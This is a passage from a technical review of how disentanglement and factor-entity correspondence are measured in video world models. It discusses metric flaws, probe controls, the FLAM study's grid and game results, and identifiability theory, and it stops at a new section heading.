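Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, show that several scores can fall when a model improves. Their example uses blue and yellow squares and circles and a latent state of two numbers. The first number gives colour and shape each correctly 75% of the time, and the second is noise. If the second number improves until it gives the shape correctly 70% of the time, the model is closer to having one number per property, but MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13.

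Mahon and colleagues report that DCI falls too, but their DCI score is the average of disentanglement and completeness. With mutual information as the measure of importance, this average falls from 0.50 to 0.32 because completeness falls from 1 to 0.40, while disentanglement rises from 0 to 0.24. Reporting the two scores separately therefore avoids much of this problem.

They say the flaw arises because most scores let one number represent two properties, and they propose matching each property to a different number. MCC already does this, so their claim that all existing metrics have the flaw is too strong. Their first replacement score, *single-neuron classification*, measures how accurately the matched number alone predicts its property. It rescales the accuracy a to (a − r)/(1 − r), where r is the accuracy expected by chance. In the example, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

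The second flaw is that MIG misses information that exists only in combinations of numbers. Suppose one number in green's factor and another in blue's are each a random 0 or 1, but they are equal exactly when red is in the left half of the grid. Neither number alone gives any information about red, so MIG finds no leak, although the two together determine red's side. *Neuron knockout* detects this. The tester trains a neural network to predict the property from the whole latent state, trains another without the matched number, and reports the drop in accuracy. A large drop means the rest of the latent state does not hold the property.

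The usual assumption that each property is encoded in a single latent variable can be misleading. With β-VAE, a well-known disentanglement model, a network using all the latent variables predicted the properties of simulated images in the 3dshapes dataset with 99.8% accuracy. Single-neuron classification, which used only the variable matched to each property, scored 19.9%. Removing the matched variables lowered the network's accuracy by only 8 percentage points.

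Mahon and colleagues then asked which scores predict how well a model recognises new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes. Over six models and three datasets, single-neuron classification had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy, compared with 0.57 for MIG and 0.49 for DCI. Its advantage is less clear on 3dshapes, the only dataset where results were often above chance. The correlations there were 0.85 for single-neuron classification, 0.82 for completeness and 0.80 for MIG, and with six models these differences are too small to rank the scores.

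### Chance and correlated agents

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on codes they constructed directly from known quantities, so that any wrong result came from the score rather than from training. When the code was pure noise, with one number for every two samples, MCC was 0.83, while the R² of a probe, the share of a quantity's variance that the probe explains on held-out data, stayed near zero. MCC is above zero on noise because the largest of many chance correlations is rarely zero. Their analysis puts the expected MCC for noise at roughly √(2 ln m / n) or more, for m numbers and n samples, which is about 0.13 for 64 numbers and 500 labelled frames.

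An untrained network can also score well above zero. Racah and Chandar trained linear probes to read object coordinates in 20 Atari games. The average R² was 0.39 for a network with random weights, 0.45 for their trained slot model and 0.84 for a network trained on the true positions. Training therefore raised the slot model's average by only 0.06. In Pitfall, the random network scored 0.50 and the trained slot model 0.27. Random filters preserve much of the information in the image, so a probe can find objects in their output. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting every metric for a random or constant encoder of the same size, and this control should accompany any DCI score.

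Agents that move together cause a different error. If green always follows red at roughly the same distance, a probe can predict red's position from a factor that holds only green's. The correlation also raises MCC. For a code made of 2 × red + green and red + 2 × green, MCC is 0.89 when the two positions are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the code is equally mixed in both cases. Joshi and colleagues found the opposite error in the disentanglement score, which falls to near zero even for moderately mixed codes. They prefer R² when quantities are correlated. But R² measures only how predictable a quantity is, as *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* points out, so it cannot show which factor holds red's position.

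In a simulator, the best remedy is to break the correlation by placing the agents independently and scoring those frames. Where that is impossible, the tester can measure how well the cue alone predicts red. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does something similar for language models by training the same classifier on surface features of the text. The equivalent for video would be a probe that receives only green's position or the frame number. If it predicts red as well as the probe on the latent state does, the latent-state probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents red.

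A probe can also score misleadingly well when frames from the same clip appear in both the training and test sets, because it can match a test frame to a neighbouring training frame. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) therefore assigns whole episodes to either training or testing, and *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) uses grouped cross-validation.

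### How powerful a probe should be

A latent state that copied the pixels would contain the position of every visible object, and a large enough network could learn to locate a red object from it. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the general point from earlier work that an expressive enough probe can recover anything computable from the model's input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline.

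The usual baseline is the *control task* of Hewitt and Liang, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. The tester trains the same probe on random labels and reports *selectivity*, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. The real task might be to name the quarter of the grid that red is in. For the control, the tester gives each of the 64 cells a random label from 1 to 4 and trains the probe to predict the label of red's cell. Suppose a large probe gets 98% on the real task and 95% on the control. It can evidently memorise an arbitrary rule, so its 98% is weak evidence about how the model organises position. A small probe that gets 93% on the real task and 30% on the control provides much better evidence.

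The random labels have to follow a consistent rule, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains for text, where each word type gets its own label. If the tester instead shuffles the labels across frames, no probe can predict them on new frames better than chance. Shuffling still helps to find the chance level and detect leaks between training and test data. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which shuffled the labels of whole sequences, the control accuracy was about 50%, 24% and 18% on three tasks, because the tasks differed in the number and frequency of their labels. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also shuffle the targets, but give their control probe the simulator's true state as input. This control measures the error of a probe that has learned nothing useful, but not how much the probe itself computes from the world model's latent state.

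Recent papers run these controls in different ways. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that probes on LLaVA-NEXT, a model that answers questions about images, reached only 10% to 16% on a control version of an object recognition task. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) varies the width of probes on robot-control models and compares real with shuffled labels at each width. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that two kinds of random control differed more in spread than in average, so it divides each result by its control's spread. Testers could repeat the control many times for DCI and divide by its spread in the same way.

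*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) uses the same probe design, with about 15.9 million parameters, for every video encoder it compares. This prevents an encoder from scoring higher because of a better probe, but all the scores may still depend heavily on what the probe learns rather than on what the encoder represents.

Small probes can miss information that is encoded in a more complicated form, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that researchers dispute the preference for them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear mixture, which preserves all the information. Linear probes did poorly on the result, while nonlinear probes recovered the state perfectly.

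One option is to report both linear and nonlinear probes. *LeWorldModel* (2026), the paper that introduced LeWM, uses a linear probe to test whether information is easily accessible and a nonlinear one to test whether it is there at all. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWM on a simulated pair of rooms, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.9977 for the agent's position and the nonlinear one 0.9994, so position is almost linear in the latent state. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), an extra training target made the linear probe worse but the nonlinear one better in a two-room environment. Plotting the probe's error against its size gives a more complete picture. *DCI-ES* (2022) uses this curve to add a fourth score, *explicitness*, to DCI.

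### What labels and probes leave out

These scores all cover only the quantities the tester has labelled. If a factor encodes both the red object's position and the floor's pattern, but the floor is unlabelled, it still gets a perfect disentanglement score. Labelling the background, camera and lighting reduces this risk, but no list of labels is complete. Some labels are also unusable. On the 3D scenes, Dang-Nhu's probes for an object's rotation had errors above 100% with every model, because turning a sphere or an upright cylinder doesn't change the picture.

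The choice of quantities to test also matters. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's experiments, world models trained on pixels gave accurate positions but noticeably worse velocities than models trained on the true state. A grid test that checks each agent's cell but not its heading could miss a similar gap.

A probe applied to encoded frames doesn't test the dynamics network. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this without any learned model. They planned with the true physics of the cart and pole, added increasing noise to each predicted step, and left the state unchanged. Probes stayed at an R² of 1 throughout, while rollouts and task performance got worse. Testing prediction requires applying the probe to the model's predicted states and comparing the result with the true future. Over long rollouts, even this can mislead, because predicted states may drift away from the encoded states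 on which the probe was trained, and the probe's errors then look like the world model's errors.

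## One study that measured both prediction and correspondence

In *Factored Latent Action World Models*, the source of the four-agent grid, Wang and colleagues scored the same models on both prediction and factor-entity correspondence. They compared their factored latent action model (FLAM) with five other models and with altered versions of FLAM. The two kinds of score often rank the models differently.

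### How FLAM works

Wang and colleagues first train an encoder and decoder to reproduce single frames, then freeze both. A network based on slot attention splits the encoder's features for frame t into K slots. Each slot also attends to its own earlier values, a mechanism called temporal attention, which helps it stay with the same agent. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) infers a latent action for each slot i, and a forward dynamics model (FDM) predicts that slot's next value:

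$$a_t^i=\text{IDM}(s_t^{1:K},\,s_{t+1}^i),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}^i=\text{FDM}(s_t^{1:K},\,a_t^i)$$

The superscript 1:K means all the slots. FLAM uses the same two networks for every slot, so what it learns about red turning left also applies to blue. A final network combines the predicted slots into features for the next frame, and training reduces the distance between the predicted and real features. A penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, limits how much information each latent action carries.

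Both models receive all the current slots, so the prediction for red can account for green standing in its way. But when the forward model predicts slot i, it receives only that slot's latent action. If one slot holds both red and green, its latent action has to specify two moves, which means 16 combinations instead of four, while another slot's latent action has no move to specify. If each agent has its own slot, each agent's latent action has to specify only one move.

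FLAM's slots therefore learn from predicting the next frame. *PlaySlot* (Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2025), the closest competing method, first trains a slot model called SAVi to reconstruct the current frame, and only then trains the inverse and forward models on SAVi's slots. The reconstruction stage does not reward a slot for separating things that move independently.

### The ten-step prediction test

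Besides the grid, the datasets are three video games from the Procgen collection (Bigfish, Leaper and Starpilot) and nuPlan, a set of real driving videos from a front-facing camera. FLAM has four factors on the grid and 16 on the other datasets.

Genie and AdaWorld infer one latent action for the whole scene. Genie picks it from a list of codes, while AdaWorld uses a continuous code with a penalty. SlotFormer uses SAVi slots, as PlaySlot does, but has no latent actions. A model called World Model receives the recorded actions instead of inferring any. All the models use the same pretrained encoder, and the total size of the latent actions is the same whether a model has one or K.

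In the test, each latent action model infers its actions from the true frames and then generates ten steps from its own output. The scores therefore include help from the future, as in Genie's own evaluation. The last column gives the reconstruction ceiling, and all figures are PSNR in decibels:

| Dataset | FLAM | PlaySlot | Genie | AdaWorld | SlotFormer | World Model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
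| Grid | 56.5 | 56.5 | 33.9 | 24.0 | 24.9 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| Bigfish | 30.8 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 30.3 | 19.6 | 23.9 | 34.4 |
| Leaper | 38.1 | 27.5 | 35.0 | 23.3 | 21.4 | 24.7 | 40.3 |
| Starpilot | 29.3 | 18.3 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 19.8 | 25.8 | 32.6 |
| nuPlan | 19.7 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 14.0 | – | 21.7 |
| Average | 34.9 | 29.1 | 28.1 | 24.7 | 19.9 | – | 37.1 |

FLAM has the best PSNR, or ties for it, on every dataset. A near-perfect grid score, which has a one-fifth weight, inflates PlaySlot's average. Without the grid, PlaySlot averages about 22 dB and drops behind both Genie (26.6) and AdaWorld (24.9), while FLAM averages 29.5.

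FLAM also scores higher than World Model, which receives the true actions, but in the Procgen games those actions are only the player's. FLAM's inverse model receives the true next frame and can pass on how every fish moved, so its 7 dB lead on Bigfish is weak evidence that it forecasts fish better. On the grid, where World Model receives all four agents' actions, the lead shrinks to 0.4 dB. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining lead to World Model treating the four actions as a single joint action, which generalises poorly to rare combinations.

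SlotFormer's 24.9 dB on the grid is roughly what a model scores without information about the agents' next moves. FLAM fell to the same 24.9 dB when Wang and colleagues raised β to 0.01, 50 times its usual value, and its SSIM and LPIPS came within 0.001 of SlotFormer's. This is probably because a penalty that strong leaves no information in the latent actions. Varying β between 0.00001 and 0.001 made almost no difference.

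AdaWorld scores no better than SlotFormer on the grid, even though its latent action can represent what happened. Capacity is probably not the main obstacle for single-action models. In a further test, Wang and colleagues gave Genie as many codes as there were joint actions, and gave AdaWorld a latent action as large as all of FLAM's latent actions combined. FLAM's predictions still degraded much less as the number of agents grew. A model with one code per joint action has to learn each combination of the agents' actions separately.

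On nuPlan, FLAM leads AdaWorld by only 1.6 dB, but roughly 60% of FLAM's squared error would remain even with perfect dynamics. Once that part is subtracted from both models, FLAM's error is less than half of AdaWorld's. FVD, where lower is better, gives the same order, with 1,946 for FLAM, 2,309 for AdaWorld and 2,906 for PlaySlot. Perfect dynamics would score 1,025. The study reports no other scores on real video. An earlier workshop version, *FLAM*, also listed sports datasets, which the ICML paper leaves out.

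### How the study scores correspondence

To measure correspondence, Wang and colleagues use a variant of DCI. They test models with four factors on unseen grid videos with four agents. DCI is usually based on a table of importances, as in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), but Wang and colleagues use a probe's probabilities instead. Their probe f is a linear classifier, shared across all slots, that takes one slot and gives a probability for each grid cell.

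If y^j is the cell that agent j occupies, the Hungarian algorithm pairs slots with agents by finding the pairing τ with the lowest total cost:

$$\tau=\arg\min_{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{K}-\log f(y^{\tau(i)}\mid s^i)$$

The probe then trains to name the cell of the agent paired with each slot. After training, the probabilities become shares:

$$P^{ij}_{\text{dis}}=\frac{f(y^j\mid s^i)}{\sum_k f(y^k\mid s^i)},\qquad P^{ij}_{\text{comp}}=\frac{f(y^j\mid s^i)}{\sum_k f(y^j\mid s^k)}$$

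The usual entropy formulas then turn these shares into disentanglement (D) and completeness (C). D is high if a slot points to one agent's cell much more strongly than to the other agents' cells. C is high if only one slot points to a given agent's cell. D is averaged over slots and frames, and C over agents and frames. Informativeness (I) is how often the probe's most likely cell is the paired agent's cell.

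D leaves out the probability that the probe assigns to empty cells. If the probe gives red's cell a probability of 0.02, each other agent's cell 0.0001, and spreads the rest over empty cells, D is 0.93 even though the probe can barely locate red. Measuring informativeness would reveal this problem.

None of these scores can detect a slot that stores information about other agents as well as its own. Suppose every slot stored the positions of all four agents, with a different agent listed first in each slot. The probe would learn to read only the first entry, and D, C and I would all be 1. FLAM has little reason to store positions this way, because its forward model receives all the slots, but a high D on this test does not rule it out. This D is also not comparable with the D of a study that uses importances.

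The study also matches slots to agents separately in each frame, so its scores don't reflect cases where slots swap agents between frames. Wang and colleagues' random-code baseline scores 0.32, 0.30 and 0.10. D is above zero because noise makes the four probabilities unequal. A blind guess picks the correct cell out of 64 only 1.6% of the time, but the guessed cell contains one of the four agents about 6% of the time, and the matching can then pair the slot with that agent. An untrained slot network would have been a stricter baseline.

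### Prediction and correspondence side by side

The grid is the only dataset with both kinds of score. The table includes two altered versions of FLAM, described below.

| Model | PSNR (dB) | D | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 56.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| PlaySlot | 56.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| SlotFormer | 24.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Global-Coupled FLAM | 56.3 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| FLAM without temporal attention | 51.6 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
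| Random codes | – | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

FLAM and PlaySlot tie on PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FVD. Both have reached the limit set by the decoder, so prediction scores can't distinguish them. In one example video, PlaySlot puts the red and purple agents in the same slot and still predicts every frame correctly. Evidently, a single latent action can describe two agents' moves on a grid this simple.

More surprisingly, SlotFormer is more than 30 dB worse than PlaySlot at prediction but slightly better at correspondence. The two scores concern different parts of the model. The probe reads slots taken from real frames, before any prediction happens, while SlotFormer predicts poorly because it doesn't receive the agents' moves as input. Both models get their slots from SAVi, so their dynamics networks should not affect D, and the 0.04 gap probably reflects variation between training runs or in the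 evaluation. FLAM's lead over SlotFormer is 0.06, and the study reports one value per model with no spread, so this result suggests but does not firmly establish that prediction-trained slots beat reconstruction-trained ones on the grid.

Global-Coupled FLAM gives each slot's inverse model all the next slots and gives the forward model all the latent actions. Any latent action can then help to predict any slot, so the model can merge two agents without making its predictions worse. Unused latent actions can carry the information about the agents' moves. PSNR falls by only 0.2 dB, but the model tends to put several agents into one factor.

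Merged slots can explain the DCI scores. As in the earlier example of merged agents, completeness is perfect, and D would be 0.50 if the probe gave the two agents' cells equal probability. But the matching assigns each slot only one agent to learn, which pushes the probe to favour one of the two, and a 90/10 preference gives a D of 0.77. D can therefore be as high as the measured 0.79 even with a good deal of merging. Informativeness shows the merging more clearly. With four agents in two slots, the other two slots contain no agent, so only half the answers can be right except by luck. The measured informativeness is 0.58.

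**FLAM without temporal attention** initializes each slot from its value in the previous frame, as in SAVi, but doesn't use earlier frames. PSNR drops by 4.9 dB, meaning the squared error triples, and FVD rises from 2.9 to 36.6. The errors are most visible in the last few frames of a rollout. PSNR is still 51.6 dB, far above Genie's 33.9 dB, but D falls to chance level.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to factors that switch agents over time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the matching allows switches between frames. The slots must also fail, within single frames, to hold one agent's position in a form that a linear probe can read. Prediction may still work because the slots don't have to carry the whole scene. *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026), a set of slides by the study's first author, shows that the network that combines the predicted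 slots also uses the current frame's features. The slots might then hold little more than what is about to change. PlaySlot's slots also lack temporal attention but score 0.81, so temporal attention seems to matter mainly for slots that learn by prediction.

### The number of factors and agents that act alike

Wang and colleagues also trained FLAM on the four-agent grid with 2, 4, 8 and 16 factors. PSNR was 53.4 dB with two factors and 56.5 dB with four or more. In the example masks, the two-factor model puts two agents in each factor, while the others put one agent in each of four factors and leave any extra factors unused. FLAM did better in this respect than the slot models trained to reconstruct images that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, which tended to split objects when they had spare slots.

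The evidence for it is weaker than for the four-factor model, because the sweep includes prediction scores and pictures but no DCI. As defined, DCI needs one slot per agent, so a tester would have to extend the matching to allow for empty slots. The prediction scores alone are not much help. Putting all four agents into two factors lowers them by 3.1 dB, but merging can also lower them very little, as in Global-Coupled FLAM.

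In a separate experiment, two of the four agents, red and green, always took the same action, but from different positions. FLAM, which had three factors, put red and green in the same one. If the agents choose their actions at random, each independent choice takes 2 bits to describe. With red and green together, the three latent actions need 6 bits in total. If red shared a factor with blue instead, that factor would need 4 bits, and green's and purple's would need 2 bits each, for a total of 8. The penalty on information therefore favours grouping agents that act alike, even if they look different.

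With three factors and four agents, though, at least two agents had to share a factor. The experiment shows which pair FLAM merges in that case, but not whether it would still merge red and green if it had a fourth factor. According to Wang's slides, the model can separate them when it has more factors. The question matters for traffic because cars in a queue start and stop almost together. Putting two such cars in one factor is consistent with the training objective, but it doesn't meet the definition of factor-entity correspondence.

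### Outside the grid

The DCI scores cover only position, in one simple environment with exactly as many factors as agents. They don't cover heading, which matters just as much for predicting an agent's next move. For the games and the driving video, the only evidence of correspondence is example pictures in which coloured masks show the region each slot attends to.

The pictures show mixed results. One slot consistently follows the player's fish in Bigfish, and one stays with the player's ship in Starpilot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other bindings in Starpilot are less consistent, and explain that FLAM still predicts reasonably well because most of the other objects move at constant speed. Their preferred model is therefore another case of good prediction without reliable correspondence. On nuPlan, FLAM follows a grey car from the centre of the picture to the right fairly accurately,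 whereas PlaySlot and SlotFormer largely ignore the cars. We can't judge from a few chosen clips how often a slot stays with one car. Running a tracker such as SAM 2 on the videos and scoring the slots against its tracks with IDF1 or HOTA would give a first estimate.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether FLAM's latent actions help to train a game-playing policy when few action labels are available. They recorded a million frames of expert play and trained a small decoder on 1,000 or 10,000 labelled frames to turn latent actions into real ones. They used it to label the whole recording and trained a policy to imitate the result. The comparison policy learned only from the labelled frames. The scores are average returns per game:

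| Game | Labelled frames | With FLAM's labels | Labelled frames only | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Bigfish | 10,000 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Starpilot | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Starpilot | 10,000 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 1.1 |

FLAM's latent actions clearly help with 10,000 labels, but with 1,000 the decoder is too unreliable to add much, and on Starpilot it adds nothing. The experiment includes no policy trained the same way on Genie's or PlaySlot's latent actions, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from having one latent action per factor and how much from having latent actions at all. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (Nam, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) later compared FLAM with other latent action models on simulated running robots and found it "highly competitive".

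## Why accurate prediction does not settle the factors

Two of the grid models that Wang and colleagues tested merged agents into one factor and still predicted almost perfectly. Longer training or more video won't necessarily correct this, because a code that mixes factors can fit the data exactly as well as one that separates them. Statisticians study this problem as *identifiability*. A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data, so unlimited data would single out one setting.

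Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the idea with a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is 84% both when μ = σ = 1 and when μ = σ = 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings.

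### Rotating two factors

Let r and g be the positions of the red and green agents along a line, independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

$$u_1=\frac{r+g}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{g-r}{\sqrt2}$$

Each new factor has variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of g and r, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (r, g). A decoder can compute r = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and g = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and draw the same picture, so the two models fit any set of pictures equally well.

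The correspondence scores are lower for the mixed factors. Each mixed factor has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each agent's position, so MCC falls from 1 to 0.71. Disentanglement and completeness fall from 1 to 0, although a linear probe on both factors still recovers both positions perfectly.

Rotation leaves the distribution unchanged only because the positions are normal. If they were uniform between −1 and 1, the pairs (r, g) would fill a square, and rotating it would produce a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners u₂ must be near zero, so the new factors are no longer independent. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to recover non-normal factors from linear mixtures, up to their order and scale. But neural decoders aren't linear, so a network could map each uniform factor to a normal one, rotate the pair, and map the results back to uniform factors.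 The new factors would be independent and uniform, but each would combine r and g.

### The same problem in video

A world model has a decoder g that turns the latent state z into a frame and a dynamics network F that computes the next state from z and the action a. Let m be any reversible mixing of the state. Another model can store m(z) and use

$$\hat F(\hat z,a)=m\big(F(m^{-1}(\hat z),a)\big),\qquad \hat g(\hat z)=g\big(m^{-1}(\hat z)\big)$$

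Each step undoes the mixing, applies the true dynamics and mixes the result again. The two models produce identical frames throughout a rollout, for every sequence of actions.

If the grid's columns are numbered 0 to 7, a model's two factors could be r + g and r + 2g, where r and g are the red and green agents' columns and both sums are taken modulo 8, so that 8 becomes 0. With red in column 3 and green in column 6, the factors are 1 and 7. Subtracting the first factor from the second gives green's column, 6. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives −5, which is 3 modulo 8, red's column. If the agents' columns are independent and all equally likely, so are the two factors, and the first factor alone gives no information about red's column. A planner cannot move red alone by editing one factor, yet every prediction score is the same as for a model with a separate factor for each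 agent.

Some ways of mixing the factors may be harder for real networks to learn than others, so a trained model can still end up with separate factors, but its prediction score isn't evidence that it did.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Locatello and colleagues proved a general version for still images. If two or more independent factors have a distribution with a density, infinitely many reversible functions can turn them into new factors that each depend on every old one, while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A method that receives only images cannot distinguish the original model from the mixed one, so its code must be mixed relative to at least one of them.

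A model may still learn separate factors in practice. The theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating images, and real scenes may have structure that a model can exploit if its built-in assumptions match the data. The theorem also assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Finally, it treats images as unordered, so it does not cover learning from temporal structure, which they name as a promising way around the problem.

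"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports results from more than 12,000 models trained on seven image datasets, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A small gap between single training runs is therefore weak evidence for choosing one method over another.

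They also tried to pick good models without labels, using reconstruction error and other quantities available during training. Some of these correlated with disentanglement on some datasets, but not consistently. Choosing the world model with the lowest prediction error is the same kind of selection.

Tuning on labelled data did not transfer well either. Models whose settings were chosen with one disentanglement score on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same score and dataset with a new seed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score also changed. The models were small, had no slots and were trained on simple images, so the percentages may not apply to video models, but the lack of a label-free criterion probably applies to them too.

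### Clues from time

Suppose red's position has a correlation of 0.4 with its position one frame later, and green's has a correlation of 0.6. The two agents move independently, so red's past does not help predict green's future. After the 45-degree rotation, each mixed factor has a correlation of 0.5 with its own next value and 0.1 with the other's. A model that requires each factor to depend only on its own past can therefore rule out the rotation. If both agents had a correlation of 0.5, the cross-correlation would be zero and the rotation would again be undetectable.

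Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) used this idea in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* to build a training method for nonlinear mixtures. A network learns to distinguish observations paired with their own history from observations paired with a random history. They prove that the method recovers the factors if the factors are independent given the history and the history affects them in sufficiently varied ways. Four grid agents that follow identical rules are a difficult case because their behaviour over time does little to distinguish them.

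### Changes that touch few factors

If only the red object moves, a code that keeps the factors separate changes in one place, while a code that mixes them usually changes in several. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), a review, lists a proof that individual factors can be recovered when each one influences only a few others at the next time step.

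The column code shows why limiting information helps. Suppose red and green each either stay still or step right, with equal probability. With separate factors, describing each change takes 1 bit, or 2 in total. In the mixed code, the first factor rises by 0, 1 or 2, which takes 1.5 bits on average, and the second rises by 0, 1, 2 or 3, which takes 2 bits, for a total of 3.5. FLAM's information penalty therefore favours the separate factors but does not guarantee them, and this preference depends on the agents acting independently.

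Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalWAM*, study robot models that generate both video and actions, and use sparsity to separate the part of the state that is relevant to the actions. A robot stacking blocks should act on the positions of the blocks, but the model also needs information about the tablecloth to predict the video. They prove that a model can fit the frames and actions perfectly while its actions depend on variables that mix the blocks with the tablecloth. If the model has no more links from variables to actions than the true mechanism, and some technical conditions hold, the variables that drive its actions contain only the relevant information. Those variables may still mix the positions of two blocks with each other. Nobody knows the true number of links for a real robot, so the working system uses a sparsity penalty instead.

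### Known interventions and recorded actions

If a tester moves only the red object and two of the model's factors change, the code is mixed. Interventions are therefore a powerful clue, and *Do-JEPA* (2026) cites several proofs that they identify causal variables where observation alone does not. Some of these proofs require knowing which factors each intervention affects.

Recorded actions don't necessarily provide this. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, analyse models that predict the next latent state rather than the next picture. The true state follows

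$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t+\text{noise}$$

with normally distributed states, actions and noise, and each frame determines the state completely. Training minimises the squared prediction error while keeping the code normally distributed. They prove that, under two conditions, the best model stores y = Qz and predicts

$$F(y,a)=QAQ^{\top}y+QBa$$

where Q is a rotation or reflection. Every choice of Q reaches the same minimum loss. For the two agents with correlations of 0.4 and 0.6, the 45-degree rotation gives dynamics in which each factor depends on itself with weight 0.5 and on the other with weight 0.1. The data contain the clue from time, but the loss does not reward a model for using it.

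One condition of the guarantee is that every true direction of the state must be easier to predict than any nonlinear function of the state. Without actions, green's position has a frame-to-frame correlation of 0.6, so its square has a correlation of 0.6² = 0.36. This is just below red's 0.4, so the condition holds. If a slow truck has a correlation of 0.95 and an erratic pedestrian has 0.5, the square of the truck's position has a correlation of 0.90, which exceeds the pedestrian's, and the guarantee no longer applies. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the error changed smoothly across this boundary, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

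The other condition is that actions must vary even when the state is the same. If this leftover variation has a standard deviation of σ, a predictor's squared error under broadly varied actions can be 1/σ² times its excess error on the recorded actions, or 100 times when σ = 0.1. This is a bad case constructed for illustration and is not typical.

The remaining rotation matters less for some uses than for others. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a related result for a setting without actions, and shows that the rotation does not affect planning if the planning objective is the same after any rotation, as with straight-line distance to a goal. A planner can then succeed without factor-entity correspondence, but steering red alone still requires finding red's direction. In the linear model, a recorded action that affects only red would reveal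 this direction, because changing the action moves the predicted state along it.

The guarantee also depends on how the data were collected. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles were normally distributed, a linear probe recovered them with an R² of up to 0.95. When the data were recordings of goal-directed movement, the code's overall fit to the true angles never exceeded 0.5. Such recordings make up most robot data, and they break several of the theorem's assumptions.

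### One slot for each pixel

A guarantee can also come from restricting how the decoder renders the scene. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, assume that each pixel depends on at most one object and that the parts of an object share information, such as its position. They prove that an invertible model whose decoder also uses at most one slot per pixel recovers the objects. The slots may come in any order, and each may encode its object's properties in its own way.

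The proof relies on each slot's limited capacity. Suppose each agent has three properties, column, row and heading, and the model has two slots of three numbers each. If slot 1 drew the left halves of both agents, it would need all six properties, because each half depends on all three properties of its agent. Three numbers can't hold six independent properties, so slot 2 would have to supply the rest, and some pixels would depend on both slots. The rotated code fails for the same reason, since both factors affect red's pixels.

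Brady and colleagues measure success with a *slot identifiability score*. For each slot i and object j, they train a nonlinear probe to predict the object's properties from the slot and record its R². After matching each slot i to an object π(i), they compute

$$\text{SIS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(R^2_{i,\pi(i)}-\max_{j\neq\pi(i)}R^2_{ij}\Big)$$

A slot that predicts red with an R² of 0.95 and green with 0.20 contributes the difference, 0.75. A slot that stores both agents completely contributes 0, so the score detects extra information that the grid study's position probe could miss. But it can also give correct slots low scores. If the two positions have a correlation of 0.9, red's position alone predicts green's with an R² of 0.81, so even perfectly separate slots score only 0.19.

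In 180 models trained on synthetic data, the score was high when reconstruction error and a measure of pixels shared between slots were both low. Three existing object models trained on pictures of simple shapes showed the same trend, but their slots also held information about other objects. Each slot had 16 numbers to describe an object with five properties, so it had spare capacity to store that information. The theorem requires a code with no spare capacity, and most slot models don't meet that requirement.

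Occlusion, reflections and translucent surfaces also break the one-slot rule, so the theorem does not apply to driving video. It does not apply to FLAM either, because FLAM's final network can use all the predicted slots to produce each image patch.

### Flocks, drivers and cars

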